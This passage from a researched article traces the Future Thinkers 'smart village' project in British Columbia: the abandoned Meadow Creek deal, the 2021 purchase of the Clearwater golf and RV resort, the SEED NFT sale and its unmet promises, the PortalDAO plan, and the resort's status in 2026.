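The project would also have needed more than the C$2 million. Rutt estimated that buildings would cost at least $100,000 per adult, or $5 million for 50 adults, which he considered a fairly conservative budget. Gilliland said this was close to their own prediction. Rutt suggested reducing the amount by leasing out lots and letting residents finance their own houses. Ivanova called that round a bridge to get them onto the property and said they would need to raise quite a bit more afterwards.

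### The appraisal

During the interview, Rutt quoted Eisenhower on the value of planning and the uselessness of plans. Gilliland said he preferred Mike Tyson's version, that everyone has a plan until they get punched in the mouth.

When Rutt appeared on the founders' show on 8 December, Future Thinkers included a link for listeners who wanted to contribute to the village. In Future Thinkers' *Smart Village Update* (2021), published in February and signed "Mike, Euvie, & Team", the founders reported that in November and December they had raised the money and arranged the financing they needed. They then received the appraisal, an independent estimate of the property's value, and backed out "to protect our investors" because the asking price was too far above it.

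The founders published neither the price nor the appraised value, so the size of the gap is unknown. They also did not say whether the owners, who were supposed to become their partners, had offered to lower the price. Withdrawing was probably the right decision, because the land would have been the company's main asset, and if the village had failed, selling the land at its appraised value might not have covered the company's debts. An earlier appraisal might have saved everyone several months, though the founders may have needed firm commitments before they could make a serious offer.

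Global Ecovillage Network's *Kootenays Village* describes a different collective in the same region, which started living together in January 2021. The listing is therefore not evidence that the Smart Village went ahead anyway. It gives a total of 23, presumably the collective's members, and names only Jean-Marc La Flamme.

The founders wrote in the February update that they now had money, experience and partners across the region, and expected the next search to go faster. They asked supporters to suggest properties not on the market, share the project with friends, and help them get interviews on local radio. Mark Frazier's book *Founding Startup Societies* had encouraged them to think that a landowner or town might donate land. In return for local support, they planned to offer a free library of courses, books, software and eventually machines.

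In notes to an episode about the project, Gilliland and Ivanova were still arguing for a worldwide network of such villages. Future Thinkers later said that the founders had struggled for several months to find affordable land with the right zoning. They then looked outside the Kootenays and found the 400-acre property that, according to Future Thinkers' *Our Story*, they bought in June 2021.

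## The Clearwater property since 2021

After giving up on Meadow Creek, Gilliland and Ivanova found a very different property, a working holiday resort near the small town of Clearwater in the interior of British Columbia. The 400-acre resort had a campsite, an RV park and a nine-hole golf course. In spring 2021, Future Thinkers reopened the project to investors and asked for an additional $650,000 by the end of April to complete the purchase. The founders were presumably counting on some of the money people had pledged the year before.

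On 28 April, Future Thinkers (2021) released an episode about the site, which had 80 spots for campers, a private lake, two creeks and a large forest. According to the show notes, the nearest town was half an hour away and a small regional airport was two hours away. The founders were pleased that it had "the right zoning". Gilliland had liked the lack of zoning at Meadow Creek, but a resort that already took paying guests was probably a safer choice. It could earn money in its first summer, although the founders would have to run a campground and a golf course while they tried to build a village.

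### Paying for the land

The founders were still short of money after the April deadline. On 25 May, Future Thinkers (2021) announced that they were trying to complete the purchase by 18 June, partly by selling NFTs. They eventually reached their goal of $2 million, the same amount they had wanted for the first village. On its NFT sale page, Future Thinkers divides this into $830,000 "raised" and $1,170,000 "financed", without defining either word. "Financed" most likely means borrowed from a bank or from the sellers. If so, debt covered nearly 60 percent of the total, or more if supporters lent some of the $830,000.

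The founders have not published what they paid for the resort. *This BC Golf Resort and Campsite Could Be Yours*, an undated article in the Vancouver outlet 604 Now, advertised it for $1,999,000, with two houses and an expected revenue of $250,000 to $500,000. The article does not mention Gilliland or Ivanova. It gives the resort's age as 20 years, and the resort opened in 1998, so the article is probably from around 2018. The founders may have paid a different price in 2021, but their $2 million goal suggests that the price had not changed much.

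In a later recap, Future Thinkers said the founders had raised "just enough money" from family, friends and listeners to buy the property. That probably left them little for building.

### The date of the purchase

The recap dates the purchase to June 2021. Future Thinkers says on its "about" page that the founders crowdfunded the purchase of the 400 acres in 2020. The 2020 date is almost certainly a mistake, because they did not announce that they had found the property until spring 2021 and were still collecting money for it in late May.

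The mistake on the "about" page probably comes from confusing the two campaigns. The money the founders raised in 2020 was for Meadow Creek.

The exact day they completed the purchase is less clear. They were aiming for 18 June, and the recap's date fits that. On 19 August, Future Thinkers announced that the project had "officially started", thanked volunteers and NFT buyers, and invited people to visit, giving the Wells Gray resort's website. The founders kept running the property as a resort under its existing name, Wells Gray Golf & RV Resort.

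### The first token

The founders first announced their NFT in late May 2021 as the SMART VILLAGE token, to go on sale on 1 June. Future Thinkers promised to plant a tree, or a hemp plant for making hempcrete, for each token sold. Owners would also get discounts, access to a private online group, later sales and invitation-only events, and a chance to join future DAOs (groups that use blockchain tokens to manage shared decisions or funds).

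By the time the sale opened, they had renamed it the SEED. It was basically the same product with a gardening theme, but some of the promises were a little weaker. The first announcement had promised access to future token drops, while a revised version of the episode notes offered a key to "potential future token drops". The tree would now be planted in the buyer's name.

The founders also talked about selling overnight stays, event tickets and shares in the cost of future buildings as NFTs. But a basic SEED did not entitle its buyer to a stay. In *Smart Village SEED*, the sale listing on the online NFT marketplace OpenSea, the founders wrote only that they "may" give randomly chosen owners a token for one free night.

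A SEED did not give its owner any part of the land either. It offered much less than the ownership tokens Gilliland had considered in 2020, and was closer to a club membership that came with a picture. This was probably sensible, because tokens that promised a share of the land or its profits could have counted as securities, and the founders had only a few weeks to prepare the sale.

It is unclear how much of the design was Gilliland's. The announcements were made on behalf of both founders, and the press release, Future Thinkers' *First Ever NFT Launches to Fund Smart Village and Regenerative ‘Living Lab’*, quotes only Ivanova. It also calls the two "long-term residents of BC", which is an exaggeration, since they had spent most of the previous nine years abroad.

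### How a SEED was meant to grow

Each SEED began as an "unplanted" picture. When the founders were ready to plant real trees, the owner could choose to plant the digital seed too. It would permanently become a random plant from the village's garden design, with some plants much rarer than others. In the third stage, the picture would keep changing along with the village. A hemp plant might become a brick in a hempcrete building, or a tree might get a treehouse.

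Owners could also wait to plant a SEED, and they had some reason to hold on to the token. The founders planned to add rarer plants over time, and only someone who had not yet planted a SEED could get one.

Future Thinkers also offered more expensive versions: 1,000 Bronze SEEDs that would each grow into 11 plants, 100 Silver with 120 plants each, ten Gold with 1,300 each and one Diamond with 3,500. The plant counts seem to include a bonus for buying in bulk.

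The founders did not make clear whether the larger numbers applied to real trees. In OpenSea's *Silver SEED*, they promised one physical tree or plant for every token sold, and separately promised that a planted Silver SEED would yield 120 "plant tokens". On a strict reading, a Silver buyer would get 120 digital plants and one real one. If all four special versions had sold out, the founders would have owed 1,111 real plants on that reading, or 39,500 if every digital plant needed a real one. That difference is large for people who were buying the token partly to restore a logged forest.

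### Why Polygon

In their episode about the token, the founders explained why they were using Polygon, a blockchain that works alongside Ethereum. The written notes list this topic but not the reason, which was very likely cost and energy use. In 2021, a transaction on Ethereum could cost more than a cheap NFT, while one on Polygon usually cost less than a cent. Ethereum also still used huge amounts of electricity, which would have been awkward for a project that was planting trees.

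The sale page does not mention Polygon. It tells buyers to get ether, Ethereum's currency, and use it to pay on OpenSea. The founders may still have intended to use Polygon, since OpenSea also priced tokens on that network in a form of ether. But a beginner following those instructions might have ended up with money on the wrong network.

The founders said they had worked with Commons Stack and Longtail Financial on "token engineering", which means designing and testing the rules and incentives of a token system. They did not publish the results with the announcement.

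### Sales and promises

The founders do not seem to have published any sales figures for the SEED, or said how much of the $830,000 came from it. It probably paid for only a small part of the land, because it went on sale less than three weeks before the purchase deadline and the founders credited family, friends and listeners with the money in their recap. In the August announcement they told volunteers and buyers that they "couldn't have done it without you", but such thanks are too conventional to show how much the token raised. In one of the enthusiastic tweets included in the press release, a supporter urges another user to buy Diamond SEEDs, but none of the tweets mentions having bought a token.

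The digital half of the promise was late. The founders had scheduled a planting party for summer 2021, but on 16 August they were still posting concepts for the SEED's design, using other artists' work as examples. They also invited 3D artists to two group discussions about an "access token" for the village. Future Thinkers wanted a set of computer-generated trees that would also represent a village currency. The invitation is undated, but it appears after the press release in the website's list of posts, so it was probably part of the same attempt to improve the art.

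About a year after the sale, Future Thinkers described what buyers had received as "some simple animated badges" and a drone shot of the land. Buyers were also promised that the tokens would one day become "something cool and useful". Judging by this description, the SEEDs had probably not developed further by then.

It is harder to tell whether the founders planted the real trees. In their recap of the first year, they mention planning permaculture gardens but give no number of trees. They could have planted some without writing about it, but they could easily have published a count or a few photographs to show buyers that they had kept their word.

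### PortalDAO

The founders also used the recap to announce PortalDAO, which they called an evolution of the SEED. The recap probably dates from mid-2022, since they wrote in it that they had released the SEED a year earlier. They had come to think that one village was not enough and that regenerative living could spread only if many people started their own projects and helped each other. PortalDAO would connect village builders, artists and blockchain developers around the world.

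People would join by holding an NFT from a new collection called Archetypes, a name that recalls the podcast's earlier series on figures such as the Warrior and the Queen. SEED owners would get a new NFT for free, along with everything the founders had already promised them and "a few extras".

The DAO would manage "the lab aspect of the village", presumably the experiments in building, farming and governance. That seems to leave the land and the resort with the existing owners. Little else is clear about how PortalDAO would have worked, because the announcement uses phrases such as "a metamodern dojo" and "a bootloader for Game B" without explaining what members would vote on, whether they would control any money, or what would happen if they wanted an experiment that the landowners did not.

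The timing was also bad, as cryptocurrency and NFT prices fell sharply in 2022. There is no good evidence that the Archetypes went on sale or that SEED owners got their replacements. By June 2026, the founders' page for the land project did not mention tokens or a DAO.

### Running a campground

The founders had more than 3,000 visitors in their first two months, and concluded that interest in the land and the project was "far bigger" than they had expected. Visitors averaged about 50 a day, in the middle of summer, at an established campground with 80 spots and a golf course. Most of them probably came to camp or play golf, so the total was good news for the business but isn't evidence that 3,000 people were interested in a village.

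The founders spent much of the first year on maintenance. They wrote that they had learned to deal with wild animals, drive and repair heavy machinery, fix sewers and water lines, and install satellite internet. Jim Rutt had questioned them closely about sewage and internet access at Meadow Creek. They later posted a video about that year, which Future Thinkers lists as "Hard Lessons From The First Year at The Village".

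For the May to October 2023 season, the founders offered free camping and golf to people who would help with the work. Future Thinkers wanted skilled tradespeople, hobby builders and general labourers. Possible projects included installing a bathroom, framing the inside of a house, assembling domes for glamping (camping with some comforts), building a tiny cabin and renovating existing ones. Less skilled helpers might weed, clean or chop wood.

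Applicants had to pass a video interview. They also had to bring their own tent or RV, unless a bunk cabin was free, and pay for their own food, transport and insurance. The founders offered shared bathrooms and showers, a power outlet, limited cooking facilities and Wi-Fi near the office. They warned that nights could drop below freezing in May and October and that summer days sometimes passed 40 degrees Celsius. They did not say how many hours of work they expected in return.

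This offer was less generous than the exchange Ivanova had suggested for the first village, which included food. A carpenter could have earned far more elsewhere, so it mainly suited people who wanted to spend a summer there anyway. The founders called the project "still in its infancy" and listed its amenities as an RV park, a campsite and a golf course, the same facilities they had bought two years before.

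### The advertised village

Future Thinkers' *Smart Village* advertises a much grander plan, with a permaculture farm, a co-working space, a recording studio, a gym, a wedding venue, and a makerspace for woodworking, metalwork and 3D printing. There would also be a pool, a spa, a sauna and isolation tanks. The founders wrote many of these descriptions in the present tense, including one of occasional live music in the yoga space, so a reader who stopped there could easily think they had already built all this.

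Further down the same page, they say they bought the land in summer 2021 and were still working on "key infrastructure upgrades" before developing it further. They estimate that the whole vision will take ten years or more, which means 2031 at the earliest, counting from the purchase. It would therefore be unfair to treat every missing building as a broken promise. But they don't specify what should exist after two or five years, which makes it hard for an investor to tell whether the project is on schedule.

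The founders had meant to start by building homes at Meadow Creek, but at Clearwater they planned to host visitors first and add year-round housing "over time". They have not said how many people, if any, have joined them as permanent residents.

### The project in 2026

In June 2026, Future Thinkers described the Clearwater property as a "land-based project and community" that aimed to create art, cultivate wisdom and build resilience. The founders asked readers to check back later because "this is a work in progress", which may refer to the web page rather than the property.

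They were looking for lenders and for private investors who would buy a share of the business. Next to lending, they wrote "debt restructuring", which usually means replacing existing loans or changing their terms. They did not explain which loans they meant or why. The phrase does not show that they had missed payments. Canadian interest rates rose steeply after 2021, so many borrowers had good reason to want new terms. If they still owed the whole $1,170,000, each extra percentage point of interest would cost them $11,700 a year.

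They also wanted money for more glamping domes, a food truck, a drink cart and a mobile sauna and spa. They offered a share of the profits or mezzanine financing, a riskier kind of loan that a borrower repays only after repaying its main lenders. These are sensible additions to a campground and much cheaper than a recording studio or a makerspace, but they would do more for holidaymakers than for people hoping to live in a village.

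The resort already has at least one dome. *Wells Gray Golf & RV Resort*, a listing on the campsite booking service Hipcamp, offers a 14-foot-wide dome with a queen-size bed for C$150 a night. Of the 17 guests who rated the resort there, 85 percent recommended it. The listing describes a family holiday spot and does not mention a smart village. There seems to be no local news coverage of the village either, so nearly everything known about its progress comes from the founders.

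The work-stay programme was closed, and the founders had not yet announced dates for retreats and special events. But they were looking for a video editor and for volunteers to help create a treasure hunt. The treasure hunt was probably the idea they had advertised in May 2021, when they hoped to sell NFT tickets for a self-guided tour of the property that led to hidden courses, tokens and private events.
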